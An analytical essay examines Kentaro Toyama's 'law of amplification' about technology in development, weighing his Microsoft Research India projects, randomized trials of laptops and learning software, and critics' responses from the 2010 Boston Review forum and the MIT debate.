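# Kentaro Toyama's "Geek Heresy" and the Law of Amplification

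## What did Toyama see at Microsoft Research India?

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, argues that technology amplifies the intent and capacity that people and institutions already have, but cannot make up for a lack of either. He calls this the law of amplification and explains it most fully in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy*. He arrived at the idea in Bangalore, where he spent about five years helping to run a Microsoft laboratory and testing digital tools meant for India's poor.

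Toyama studied physics at Harvard, wrote a doctoral thesis at Yale on software that tracks objects in video, and from 1997 did computer vision research for Microsoft in the United States. In 2004 his boss asked whether he would help open a research center in India, and he accepted on the spot. The Benton Institute's *He was certain technology would save the world* quotes his complaint that in his old job he was making "better gadgets for wealthy people". Sources differ on his title and the center's founding year. His curriculum vitae lists him as co-founder and assistant managing director of Microsoft Research India from 2004 to 2009, but he calls himself assistant director in an essay that DailyGood reprinted from The Atlantic's website. Stanford CDDRL's *Ten Myths of Technology and Development*, the notice for a talk, gives the founding year as 2005. He worked at the University of California,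 Berkeley, from 2010 to 2014 and has taught at the University of Michigan since 2015.

Toyama joined a field called ICT4D, short for "information and communication technology for development," which covers both the use of computers, phones and networks against poverty and the academic study of that use. People in the field were hopeful in 2004. Bangalore's software industry was booming, and Toyama and his colleagues wanted to spread some of that success to the large majority of Indians who had not shared in it. Others hoped for much more. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), Toyama recalls campaigners who wanted a computer center in each of India's 640,000 villages, and a paper suggesting that such centers could double rural incomes.

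His own tally is much bleaker. In *Putting Technology in Its Place*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Bergstein (2015) asked him about the success rate. Toyama said he had taken stock of "50-odd projects" that he had worked on or supervised, and very few had gone so well that the team wanted to expand them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that plenty of them produced interesting findings but that, to Toyama's surprise, only a handful made much difference in the lives of the poor. This is Toyama's judgment of his own work, not a systematic review. He gave Bergstein no criterion for success beyond the wish to expand, and his emphasis varies between interviews. To the American broadcaster VOA, he spoke of times when technology helped and "just as many" when it made things worse. The individual projects are better evidence than the count, and four of them are documented well enough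 to examine.

### Telecenters

A telecenter is a public room with internet-connected computers that a government, company or charity sets up in a poor community to speed its development. In India, the usual word was "kiosk". Toyama's group mostly studied telecenters that other organizations had built. *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks* (Kuriyan and Toyama, 2007) summarizes three years of this work, mainly in India with some in Ghana and Kenya. The researchers surveyed 300 kiosks and 1,000 customers and non-customers, interviewed 100 operators at length, and installed logging software on the computers at 13 sites.

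Villagers used the computers, but seldom for what the sponsors intended. At some kiosks with a range of services, government, farming and health services together made up less than a tenth of use, well behind photography, desktop publishing and games. Kiosks run as ordinary businesses mainly served students, educated young people without jobs, and the better-off, and most customers were men. Money was a constant problem. Among 50 kiosk owners surveyed in Andhra Pradesh, those in the district towns made a profit of about 8,450 rupees a month on average, while the more rural ones lost money. Operators had to attract wealthier customers to cover costs and poorer ones to satisfy the sponsor, which Kuriyan and Toyama compared to running a soup kitchen inside a five-star restaurant.

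Kuriyan and Toyama attributed the success of the kiosks that lasted to their operators. With very few exceptions, the successful kiosks were run by energetic, enterprising people, often with a second business to support the kiosk, whereas weaker operators expected the computer to provide a living by itself. Toyama later went further and called a capable, motivated person with a stake in the telecenter the single best predictor of success.

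That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers met operators whose kiosks were already doing well or badly, and it is easy to see drive in somebody whose business is thriving. Kuriyan and Toyama themselves warned of bias in their sampling. Many of the obstacles they recorded also had little to do with anyone's character. The power failed, the advice was in the wrong dialect, and a farmer who learned of a better price in a distant market had no way to get the crop there. Their most telling example of how much these practical conditions matter is e-Choupal, a much-praised network of village kiosks run by the Indian conglomerate ITC. They thought its real innovation was a set of modern weighing stations where farmers could sell grain and collect payment on the spot. The kiosks served mainly to advertise the stations, and the computers contributed almost nothing.

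### The sugarcane cooperative

Warana, a sugar-growing district in the state of Maharashtra, had one of the most famous kiosk projects in Asia. Its backers spent about $500,000, by Kuriyan and Toyama's figure, to install computers in 53 villages and link them to the local sugarcane cooperative. They had planned to supply crop prices and expert advice. Farmers did not use those services, so the cooperative used the network for the simpler task of telling each farmer how much of his cane the factory had received. By the time Toyama's team arrived, the computers were costly to maintain. Some stood in leaky fertilizer sheds, and rats were eating the equipment.

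The team replaced the computers with mobile phones in seven villages. According to *Computing and the Developing World* (Anderson and Saif, 2008), a set of university lecture slides, a farmer still went to the kiosk, but the operator now sent a short coded text message to a smartphone at the processing plant. Software on that phone turned the message into a database query and texted back the answer, which the operator wrote out and stamped. The exchange took two minutes, compared with a day or two for a report under the old system.

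Farmers liked it, used it about as much as they had used the computers, and asked for more of it. Six months in, Kuriyan and Toyama reported that the other villages were clamoring to switch, but the expansion never happened. In the DailyGood essay, Toyama blames "internal political dysfunction at the cooperative." VOA reported a rivalry between the phones' champions and the cooperative's leaders.

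Toyama presents this as a story about institutions, and the outcome supports him. But the same operators served the same farmers before and after the change, so the gains in speed and cost came from a better choice of device. Design mattered a good deal in the seven villages, though it had no effect on the decision about whether to expand the project to others.

IT World Canada's *Microsoft to expand Warana project to Vietnam* overstated the pilot's reach. It reported a plan to take the system to a whole Vietnamese province and said the original project included more than 70,000 farmers. That figure is the cooperative's entire membership, but the phones had reached only seven villages.

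### One computer, five mice

Indian government schools had far more pupils than computers, so children crowded around each machine. The child who held the mouse learned, but Microsoft's *Multimouse Makes Computer Learning a Communal Experience* reports that the others grew bored. Udai Singh Pawar, a researcher at the lab, wrote software that let several mice work on one computer at once, each with its own cursor.

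Pawar, Pal and colleagues (2007), in *Multiple mice for retention tasks in disadvantaged schools*, tested the idea on how well 238 children from poor households in rural India learned and retained English words. Some children had a computer to themselves, some shared a computer with a single mouse, and others worked in groups of five with a mouse each, using either a competitive or a cooperative version of the software. On the whole, children in the five-mouse groups learned about as many words as children who had a computer to themselves. However, the competitive version drew some children, especially boys, into fast clicking with little educational value, according to Microsoft's *Multiple Mice, One PC*. A $500 computer with five $5 mice costs $105 per child, far less than giving each child a computer.

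This result is clean, but it covers only vocabulary retention. *How well does technology solve social problems?* (University of Michigan, 2015) reports that the software failed when the team took it to surrounding schools. Toyama says this was because the first school had a supportive principal and a teacher who was keen to learn, and the others did not. This is the most useful of the four cases for his thesis, because the software stayed the same while the schools changed. It also has the least evidence behind it. We have only Toyama's word for the explanation, since the University of Michigan gives no test scores for the schools where the software failed and doesn't say how many there were.

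### Digital Green

Digital Green is the project Toyama cites most often as a success. It began with agricultural extension, which means sending trained agents to teach farmers better methods. India has more than 100,000 such agents, but each has too many households to visit, and they tend to favor the richer farmers. Rikin Gandhi, a researcher at the lab, spent more than 200 days in the field with GREEN Foundation, a charity that did this work in Karnataka, and tried ways to use video to help.

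In early trials in two villages, the team learned that video alone did very little. Audiences drifted off before the end of any film unless somebody led the session, pausing to ask questions and repeat the hard parts. They preferred to watch farmers like themselves and took little interest in expert lectures. Even after a good session, many farmers needed more help. Of 16 farmers who watched a film on growing azolla, a water fern used as fodder and fertilizer, 12 wanted to try it. Three managed on their own, three asked for a visit to check their work, and six needed an extension agent beside them throughout.

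So the team settled on a system built around a human mediator. Extension agents filmed local farmers as they learned a technique. In each village, GREEN Foundation hired a resident part-time, for up to $30 a month depending on performance, to show the films three evenings a week on a shared television and lead the discussion. These mediators were often the first to adopt a practice, so they could speak from experience.

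Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2009), in *Digital Green*, compared eight villages that had this system with eight that received only the charity's usual visits. The study covered 1,470 households and ran for 13 months, from April 2007 to April 2008. In the video villages 85% of farmers took up at least one new practice, against 11% in the others. The yearly cost per village was $630 with the videos and $840 without, because the part-time mediators took over much of the work of full-time agents. For a village of 200 households that comes to 170 adopters in one case and 22 in the other, or $3.70 per adoption against $38.18. (Most of the real villages were smaller, so the actual cost per adoption would have been higher in both groups. The tenfold ratio does not depend on village size.)

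A gap that large is hard to explain away, but the study has weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues balanced the two groups for population, irrigation and the charity's earlier work there, but do not describe random assignment. The mediators, whose pay depended on performance, kept the adoption records, though the charity's agents made random checks every week. The cost advantage relies on an estimate of how agents divided their time. The researchers counted adoptions but did not measure harvests or incomes, and they called the results preliminary. IDinsight's *Digital Green Evidence Review Summary* (2024) still cites the tenfold figure, with a note that the study had limitations. A later randomized evaluation covered 420 villages in the state of Bihar, and J-PAL's *An Evaluation of Digital Green's Agricultural Extension Program in India* lists Toyama among the researchers.

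The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the films from that of the people who showed them, since the video villages got both. Gandhi and colleagues recognized this and began testing a version in which mediators used posters instead. Their survey before the trial hints that the mediators mattered. Nearly a third of households already owned a television, and some farmers followed the government's agricultural programs on television and radio, but none of them had tried any of the practices shown or described.

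### What a trial gives credit for

Digital Green became an independent nonprofit and by 2015 was working in more than 5,000 villages. Toyama told Bergstein that in trials like Digital Green's, his lab repeatedly compared a group that had some technology with a group that did not, measured a benefit, and concluded that the technology had helped. In his view, though, the benefit had always depended also on the partners the team had chosen and the people on the ground.

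GREEN Foundation worked in both sets of villages in those trials, so the comparison shows what the videos and mediators added to its work, but not what they would add to the work of a less diligent charity. Suppose the same package raised adoption by 70 percentage points under a diligent partner and by 5 under a negligent one. Researchers who worked only with the diligent partner would report 70 and could not learn about the 5 from their data. Choosing at random which villages got the videos would not help, because the researchers would still have picked the charity. They usually pick a good one, which is sensible because a bad one would ruin the study.

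Failures need the same caution, since a sound tool can fail with a poor partner. Toyama's thesis also becomes impossible to disprove if nobody rates the partners until the results are in, because every success can then be credited to a good partner and every failure blamed on a bad one. In a fair test, researchers would rate the partners beforehand, try the same tool with strong and weak ones, and measure the outcome in both cases. The shared computer project came closest to this, but researchers measured its results only at the school where it worked.

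## What does the law of amplification claim, and do trials support it?

Toyama built a general theory from patterns such as software working in one Indian school and failing in others nearby. Information technology, Toyama wrote in 2011, has a "multiplicative, and not additive, effect on human and institutional intent and capability." Intent is what people want to do, and capability is what they are able to do, before the technology arrives. A tool multiplies capability in the direction of intent. So computers can help a competent vaccination program do more good or a corrupt office do more harm, but they achieve little where there is little capability to multiply. Toyama contrasts this with the additive account, in which a technology brings roughly the same benefit or harm wherever people introduce it.

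Toyama's wording in *Geek Heresy* is a little more cautious than in 2011, when he wrote that technology "cannot substitute for human intent or capacity where it is lacking" and allowed no exceptions. *Why Technology Alone Won't Fix Schools* (Toyama, 2015), an excerpt from the book, describes amplification as technology's "primary effect," which leaves room for other effects.

Toyama credits the idea to three earlier bodies of work, which he combined and applied to development. Philip Agre, who studied the internet's role in politics, argued that it changes nothing on its own but can amplify existing forces, and those may change something. Mark Warschauer found that computers helped well-run American schools with strong teachers, but did nothing, or did harm, in schools that were struggling with the basics. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor and colleagues proposed the "knowledge gap hypothesis", which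 holds that better-off people absorb more from the mass media, so a public information campaign can teach everybody something and still widen the gap between the more and the less educated.

### Adding, multiplying and raising the floor

Toyama gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the difference between adding and multiplying. A strong school has a capacity of 10 and a weak one has a capacity of 2. Before a technology arrives, each school's results equal its capacity.

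| What the technology does | Strong school | Weak school | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| Adds 5 to each | 15 | 7 | 8 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Multiplies both by 1.5 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 5 to 1 |
| Multiplies the strong by 2, the weak by 1.1 | 20 | 2.2 | 17.8 | 9.1 to 1 |
| Lifts anything below 6 up to 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.7 to 1 |

Toyama writes that technology "helps the rich get proportionately richer," which could mean two things. If the rich gain in proportion to what they already have, a single multiplier is enough. A multiplier of 1.5 widens the gap between the strong and weak schools from 8 to 12, but both schools improve by 50 percent. If the rich gain a larger percentage than the poor, they need a larger multiplier, and multiplication alone doesn't explain why they would have one.

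The last row is floor-raising, in which a technology supplies capacity that people lack, so the least able gain most. A spelling checker is a small example, since it does little for people who already spell well. If floor-raising is common in the areas Toyama cares about, such as schooling and health, the law is wrong there.

### Why the multipliers might differ

Toyama describes three ways technology widens inequality, each of which gives some people a larger multiplier than others. One is access. A person who can't get a technology has a multiplier of 1, and technology costs money to buy, run, repair and replace. Companies also design for customers who can pay. Africa has an estimated 2,000 or more languages, but almost all the software used there is in European languages.

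Governments and charities can subsidize access, but Toyama thinks differences in capacity would remain. He asks the reader to imagine a university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village, each with an internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for charity. The researcher would raise far more. Since the computers are identical, Toyama concludes that education, social ties, self-confidence and organizational skill must explain the difference.

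The researcher would surely raise more in total, but the law is about how much the computer adds. Even without computers, the researcher would raise more than the farmer, so the experiment needs a second round without them. The researcher would probably still show the larger gain, because email reaches wealthy friends quickly and the farmer may have none. But Toyama picked a task in which wealthy friends are the main asset, so we can learn little from it about tasks in which the computer supplies the skill a person lacks.

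The third mechanism is motivation. Toyama argues that giving people a device does not change what they want from it. His example is the telecenter customers who preferred games and films to lessons. He doesn't blame them, since well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings on career advice either, and a farmer whose harvest has always depended more on pests and weather than on effort has learned that effort changes little.

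Capacity therefore has two roles in the theory. Technology multiplies it, and it helps determine the size of the multiplier, which can even fall below 1. In the book excerpt, Toyama argues that computers may help some schools while distracting weaker ones from their main work, so that the average effect is "a wash." This allows for Warschauer's finding of harm, which a single multiplier above 1 could not. It also means that Toyama expects an average effect of zero across many schools, although a useless technology would produce the same average.

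### The myth of scale

If the multipliers are small where the need is greatest, distributing more of a technology will not help much. Toyama calls the opposite belief the "myth of scale" and thinks it attracts people because machines are much easier to multiply than skills. Buying 100,000 computers is easier than giving 100,000 children a real education, and setting up a national text-message health hotline is easier than persuading people to boil their water.

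Toyama's historical example is television. In 1964 the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm hoped that it would help poor countries build schools and modernize farming. Half of Indian households eventually had a set, but viewers mostly wanted entertainment, and television did not reliably remedy illiteracy or poverty. Toyama acknowledges evidence that cable television gave rural Indian women more power, which is hard to reconcile with his law unless the wish for change already existed.

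One Laptop per Child, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried the same thing with computers. Peru became its largest customer, with about 900,000 laptops. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in 531 rural Peruvian primary schools that followed the effects for ten years. The trial found no significant effect on academic performance, completion of primary or secondary school, or university enrollment. It found some evidence that the laptops reduced the share of pupils who moved up a grade on schedule.

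In the 2024 working paper, Cueto and colleagues report that, starting in 2009, 296 of the schools received a laptop for every pupil, each loaded with some 200 books and 39 programs. Researchers usually measure effects on test scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores are spread; a gain of 0.1 moves an average pupil past about 4 percent of the others. In Peru, the pooled second-grade results rule out average gains above 0.05 in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. A survey of 140 of the schools found that pupils had become much better at using that laptop model, by 0.40 standard deviations, but did no better on tests of reasoning and verbal fluency. More teachers in the laptop schools had received training, but their digital skills were no better than those of other teachers, and they used the laptops little in class.

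This result is strong evidence against the idea that laptops can make up for weak teaching, and the teachers' limited use of them is what Toyama would predict. However, it supports only half of the law, that laptops fail where capacity is low. The schools were all rural, taught several grades in one classroom, and were in the poorest districts of their regions, so the trial could not show that laptops succeed where capacity is high.

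### Free computers in California

The California trial comes closer to testing both halves, because the researchers recorded differences among the children before the computers arrived. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) recruited 1,123 pupils who had no computer at home, mostly seventh and eighth graders, from 15 schools. A lottery gave 559 of them a refurbished computer in the fall, and the rest received theirs at the end of the school year.

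The computers made no measurable difference to grades, test scores, credits, attendance or discipline. The estimates are fairly precise. For grades in all subjects, the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.06 on a four-point scale. Toyama cites this trial in his book as an example of technology amplifying people's appetites. He argues that children want both to learn and to amuse themselves, and that without an adult around they choose amusement.

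The children's own reports fit that only in part. The computers added about 0.8 hours a week of schoolwork on a computer, the same again of games, and 0.6 hours of social networking. Entertainment grew more, but schoolwork on the computer grew by over 40 percent. (Total homework time did not change, so the children may simply have moved some of it from paper to the screen.)

A more serious problem for Toyama is that Fairlie and Robinson looked for differences among children and found none. They had the pupils' earlier grades and test scores, and had asked them about rules at home and how they used computers, which are reasonable stand-ins for capacity, adult guidance and intent. On Toyama's account, able children with strict parents and little interest in games should have gained, and distractible children should have lost. Fairlie and Robinson found no sign of either. Comparisons within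 a sample this size could miss a modest difference, and these families were poorer than average, but this kind of evidence should have favored the law and does not.

### Gujarat: help for the weakest pupils

Both of those trials involved handing out general-purpose machines. In *Complement or Substitute?* (2008), the economist Leigh Linden tested software with a narrower purpose, which was to drill second and third graders in the mathematics they were learning in class. Linden worked with Gyan Shala, a charity that ran low-cost schools in the Indian state of Gujarat. Two children shared each donated computer on a split screen, one using the keyboard and the other the mouse.

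In 23 schools, the charity's local managers ran the program during the three-hour school day, in place of ordinary lessons. Pupils with computers finished 0.57 standard deviations behind those without. A year later, children in 37 other schools used the same software before or after class, and those with computers finished 0.28 standard deviations ahead. Computers were assigned to schools at random within each group, so each result is reliable on its own. The comparison between the two groups is less reliable, because the second group was more urban and had the program for a full year instead of half a year.

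Toyama, writing in the Boston Review in 2010, cited Linden's work as showing that computers help when they supplement a teacher and hurt when they replace one. That is a fair reading, and it fits his claim that technology cannot substitute for people. Two details fit less well. First, the schools were good by local standards, with a tightly scripted curriculum and close supervision, and their pupils had outscored public school children in a nearby city. The schools had capacity to amplify, but the computers did harm when they took time away from teaching. Linden suggests that replacing teachers does the most harm where teaching is good and may help where it is bad, which reverses the usual advice drawn from the law. Second, in the after-hours version, the weakest and the older pupils gained most, between 0.4 and 0.69 standard deviations, while most others gained little, which looks like raising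 the floor.

### Mindspark, the hard case

Mindspark is software from an Indian company, Educational Initiatives, that tests each child, sets work at the level the child has reached, and adjusts it with every answer. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) found in *Disrupting Education?* that pupils in Delhi who won free access by lottery scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi after four and a half months. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

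In their 2017 draft, Muralidharan and colleagues describe recruiting 619 pupils from five public schools. The average sixth grader was two and a half grades behind in mathematics, and pupils in the same grade were spread over five or six grade levels, so lessons that followed the textbook were too advanced for most of them. Lottery winners could attend a center six days a week for 45 minutes on the software and 45 minutes of group study with an instructor. On average, they attended 58 percent of the time.

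Pupils at every starting level gained about the same amount from the program. Among the children who lost the lottery, the weakest third made no detectable progress during those months, so the program accounted for roughly all that the weakest participants learned. This is the additive row of the table above, where the gap stays the same and the ratio shrinks.

Toyama had written that even the best educational technology delivers value "in proportion to the learning capacity of the pupil" and to the skill of the teacher. The results of the Mindspark trial in Delhi contradict the claim about pupils. The weakest third of the children were learning nothing at school, so they should have gained nothing if Mindspark had only multiplied what children were already learning there, but they did gain.

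Toyama's best reply would be that the software amplified the adults' efforts. The company had spent a decade refining it, and the instructors got children to attend and kept them working. The pupils had also volunteered, and their earlier marks were slightly above those of their classmates. Muralidharan and colleagues accept some of this, and suggest reading their result as a measure of how much technology can raise an instructor's productivity. But they also point to a concurrent trial in Delhi, in which Pratham, a respected education charity, gave pupils of the same age after-school tutoring in groups of up to 20. It offered more hours over a longer period, but had no measurable effect on test scores. Pratham's tutors were motivated, but they taught the grade-level curriculum, which most of the children could not follow. The instructors who used the software were modestly paid and needed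 no teaching credentials, yet their pupils made large gains. So even if the software amplified the instructors' efforts, it was responsible for most of those gains.

What happened after the trial supports Toyama's view more. All three centers soon closed because too few parents would pay even the subsidized fee of about $3 a month. The program had produced large gains, but neither the families nor the donors were prepared to keep it going.

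Government schools offered another route. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested Mindspark in 80 public schools in Rajasthan, 40 with the software and 40 without, where it took over between a quarter and a half of class time in mathematics and Hindi. After 18 months pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.20 in Hindi, again with similar gains for strong and weak starters. Some schools had moved lessons around to give the two subjects more time, but the gains were nearly identical where total time had not changed. Here software did replace part of a teacher's work and children learned more, the opposite of the result in Gujarat. The likely reasons are that Mindspark taught at each child's own level instead of repeating the day's lesson, and that the lessons it displaced were reaching few of the children. (School exams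 showed no improvement, since most of what the children learned was below their official grade.)

The Rajasthan program still depended on people. Each school had an assistant, paid about $150 a month, who looked after the computers and helped children log in but did no teaching. In the third year the program cut back to one assistant for every three or four schools, and use of the software fell by about half. Program staff saw the drop in the usage records and worked with the schools, and by November use had recovered. Muralidharan and Singh found no sign that an hour on the software had become less effective, only that children spent fewer hours on it. The program needed a little human help, but that help was cheap and easy to hire, unlike the missing ingredient Toyama describes. By 2024–25, J-PAL reports, Mindspark was in more than 2,200 government schools. Scale may not be a myth for a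 product like this, provided that somebody keeps monitoring usage.

### Could the law fail a test?

Toyama could answer each of these results by finding capacity somewhere new, whether in the software company, the lab assistant, or the officials who read the usage records. He has argued this way before. He wrote in the Boston Review that when a technology project succeeds, "we find positive human intent and capacity already in place." He also says that public computers do more good in American libraries than in Indian telecenters because America has better schools and institutions. Both explanations are weak for the same reason as his account of the Indian projects, which is that he identified the capacity only after seeing the results.

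If researchers measure capacity in advance, the rival accounts predict different results. Call a school's or a pupil's capacity before the technology arrives *C*, and suppose that the technology's effect is

gain = *b* + *d* × *C*

In the additive account, *b* is positive and *d* is zero, so everyone gains the same amount. If one multiplier applies to all, *b* is zero and *d* is positive. For example, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a gain of 0.5 × *C*, which is 5 for the strong school in the table and 1 for the weak one. Unequal multipliers make the gain rise even faster. Floor-raising makes *d* negative.

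With pupils' earlier test scores as *C*, trials by three research teams did not find the positive *d* that the law requires. In California, *b* and *d* were both about zero. In Delhi and Rajasthan, *b* was clearly positive and *d* was close to zero, and in Gujarat's after-hours program *d* was negative. Test scores are an imperfect measure for this purpose, because they have no natural zero and a different scoring method can stretch one end of the scale. That could obscure a small difference between strong and weak pupils, but it would not explain how children who learned almost nothing at school learned a good deal from the software.

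Toyama's experience in India makes the law most plausible for institutions, but the trials leave open whether it holds for them. This is because the Gujarat schools all belonged to one charity, the Delhi centers all belonged to one company, and the Rajasthan schools were relatively well equipped, with room for a computer lab. To rate schools before a trial, researchers could record how often teachers turn up, how much pupils learn in an ordinary year, and whether existing equipment works. To measure intent, they could ask each school to commit staff time before it knew whether it would get the software. They would also need to state in advance whose capacity counts. If the badly run schools then gained as much as the well-run ones, the law would have failed for institutions too.

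## What does the book recommend, and what did critics answer?

Critics challenged the law of amplification five years before *Geek Heresy* appeared. *Can Technology End Poverty?* (Toyama, 2010) opened a forum in the Boston Review, an American magazine of politics and ideas. Eight writers responded, and Toyama answered them. According to Inside Higher Ed, most of the eight defended ICT4D to some degree. Its columnist would also have liked to hear from people such as a trade unionist in Bolivia or a democratic activist in Thailand.

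### Failure rates and design for the poor

Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, doubted that Toyama's long list of failures mattered much. He wrote in the Boston Review that most projects in Silicon Valley fail too, and that projects should be judged by "hits and runs rather than the batting average," because one success like the iPhone makes up for several failures.

Toyama replied in *Baseball Analogies* (ICT4D Jester, 2010), a post on a blog he wrote in the character of a court jester. He complained that Fung's comparison treats some inventions as good in themselves and leaves out poor people. Neither complaint addresses Fung's argument that one large success can make up for many failures. Toyama's remarks about budgets are a better answer. A government with $100 million for a million pupils cannot buy them all computers and also train their teachers properly. If that spending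 failed, the pupils would bear the loss, whereas Silicon Valley investors gamble with money they can afford to lose.

Fung also proposed "affirmative-action engineering," which means putting more effort into technology that is especially valuable to the least advantaged. His examples were Ushahidi, a platform that maps reports from the public and that activists first used to track election violence in Kenya, and websites where citizens report problems with public services. Toyama replied that the number of complaints doesn't matter if the government has neither the intention nor the budget to deal with them. That is persuasive about complaint websites, but his more general reply concedes part of Fung's point. Toyama wrote that a better bat helps good hitters most, and that giving the worst players the best bats "will help," but that the star hitter Ichiro Suzuki would still outbat him. Fung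 had claimed only that careful design might offset technology's tendency to widen the gap, not that the weak would overtake the strong. The after-hours software in Gujarat, which helped the weakest pupils most, suggests that careful design can sometimes do this.

### Karlan's caveat

Dean Karlan, an economist who studies anti-poverty programs, agreed with nearly everything in Toyama's essay. His one caveat, in the Boston Review, is the hardest to reconcile with the law. He suggested that some tools may do good "irrespective of the intentions or effectiveness of the implementing body," or may keep going on their own once someone has started them. His example was technology that spreads price information.

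A trader with a phone can learn that grain is more expensive in another town without travelling there. Sending grain to that town brings the two prices closer together, and no charity or ministry has to run a program for this to happen. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Aker found that the arrival of mobile phones in Niger was associated with an average 20 percent reduction in grain price differences between markets, and that the effect grew as coverage expanded.

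Toyama agreed with Karlan about the need for evaluation but never answered the caveat directly. He accepted that phones had made some markets more efficient, but thought the effects were limited and the examples few. He could have said that the phones amplified the traders, who already wanted a profit and knew how to make one. That would save the law but weaken its practical lesson. Almost every market has people who want to buy low and sell high, so such a tool could work without anyone first finding an unusually good organization. Toyama's fallback was that phones spread through the market anyway, so aid money should go to what markets provide badly, such as schools and clinics. This is sensible advice about spending, but it does not defend his claim about how technology works.

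A later randomized evaluation in Niger by Aker and Ksoll narrows the caveat. Rural households that gained access to information technology and learned to use it planted a wider range of crops, especially minor cash crops grown by women. But they were no more likely to sell those crops and got no better price at the farm gate. One likely reason is that a farmer with no road to market cannot act on a better price, a point that Isaac Mbiti, an economist who has written with Aker about phones in Africa, made to SMU. Farmers using the Indian kiosks faced the same obstacle. Phones may therefore help traders, and shoppers in the expensive towns, more than isolated farmers.

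Toyama volunteered another awkward finding himself. At a conference in December 2010, Julian May presented evidence that the poorest mobile phone owners in parts of Africa were gaining wealth, apparently at a higher rate than owners who were slightly less poor. The ICT4D Jester (2010), in *Random Musings on ICTD2010*, called the analysis convincing and admitted that it "pokes a hole" in the theory. The hole was small, he thought, but broader findings of the same kind could force him to "reformulate or even retract" parts of it. (Very poor people who manage to buy a phone may be unusually enterprising, which would help his case.)

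### Phones for reading and for money

Jenny Aker, the economist behind the grain study, disputed the claim that technology favors people with more capacity. In the Boston Review she imagined a well-off reader and a farmer who both receive money from relatives by phone. The reader gets $500 a month, which is 25 percent of his income, and the farmer gets $10, which is 80 percent of hers. Aker concluded that the farmer benefits more relative to her income. But the relatives might have sent the money another way, so the phone's benefit is only the time, cost and risk it saves, plus any transfers that would not otherwise have happened.

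Aker's example from Niger is stronger. Adults there learned to use mobile phones as part of a literacy and numeracy class, and she reported that women learned faster with the phones than men did, despite having much less education. She thought this was because men could travel more freely and so had other chances to practice reading. Toyama responded that the phones had supplemented and amplified an intensive eight-month program run by the charity Catholic Relief Services.

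Toyama was right that the project provides no evidence about handing out phones without a class. But the phones did contribute something. Aker's *ABC, 123* describes a randomized evaluation in which students in the phone program improved substantially on tests and, six months after the first year of classes, had retained more than other students. Differences in teacher quality or attendance did not seem to explain the results. Toyama also did not answer the point about women. The charity's strength could explain why the classes worked, but not why the less educated students got more out of the phones.

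Ignacio Mas, who worked on financial services at the Gates Foundation, cited a much larger success, M-PESA, a payment service that the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in March 2007. A customer hands cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer then sends the money by phone, and the recipient collects cash from a shop near home. When the service began, only 19 percent of Kenyans had access to a bank account. According to *Mobile Payments Go Viral* (2010), M-PESA had 11.9 million customers, or 54 percent of adults, within about three years. Konner (2017) reports in *Mobile Banking Gives a Big Boost To Kenya's Poor* that mobile money eventually reached 96 percent of households and that women benefited particularly.

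In the Boston Review, Mas attributed M-PESA's success to a simple message about sending money home, 20,000 places to deposit and withdraw cash, shopkeepers with good reason to help new customers, and a brand people trusted. Toyama emphasized that none of these is technological, and said that M-PESA had amplified an existing custom of sending money to relatives in the countryside. But Mas had also insisted that technology was "not a mere footnote," because instant confirmation makes it safe to hand a shopkeeper your savings.

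Toyama's account explains why M-PESA was popular, and perhaps why it was hard to copy. Mas, in *Simple Truths About Mobile Money*, later conceded that people tend to exaggerate its progress outside Kenya. But the wish to help one's family is common. Most Kenyans lacked a cheap and safe way to send money, and Safaricom's phones and shops provided one when banks had not. Toyama's own advice in the forum was to "invest first in the factor that is most lacking," which for payments in Kenya was a working payment system.

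M-PESA also weakens Toyama's claim about inequality. Mas argued that any new service must widen the gap between users and non-users until half the population has joined, after which the gap closes. He admitted that the last people to join may have no electricity, and that small transfers are expensive. When $1 was sent across the country, 88 cents arrived.

M-PESA's effect on poverty is less certain. Suri (2012) describes families and friends sending money to places that were short of food, which created enough demand for suppliers to deliver food there without government trucks. This is close to the self-running process Karlan had in mind. Tavneet Suri and William Jack's research is the source of a widely repeated estimate, cited by the American free-market group FEE, that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households out of poverty. Bateman and several co-authors dispute Suri and Jack's findings.

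### Laptops at the MIT debate

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, rejected Toyama's view in a forum response titled "Laptops Work" (OLPC News, *What we'd like to hear from Nicholas Negroponte*). Earlier that year, he had told a conference that you really can give a child a laptop and walk away, and that half the children using the laptops in Peru were teaching their parents to read and write (GOOD, *Go Ahead, Give a Kid a Laptop and Walk Away*, 2010).

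Negroponte and Toyama debated at MIT on December 2, 2010. MIT News' *Tech support?* reports that Negroponte said technology had fundamentally changed places with inadequate schools, and that he blamed the failure of other projects on poor execution. Blaming execution comes close to conceding Toyama's point, since good execution takes capable people.

Rachel Glennerster, who directed J-PAL, an MIT center for randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, asked what else the money could buy. A laptop cost about $1 per child per week. Treating a child for intestinal worms cost about 50 cents a year, roughly 1 percent as much, and J-PAL studies had found that it improved attendance and achievement. She said J-PAL researchers had offered to run a trial of the laptops, but that the program had turned them down. Negroponte replied that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had already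 assessed the program favorably.

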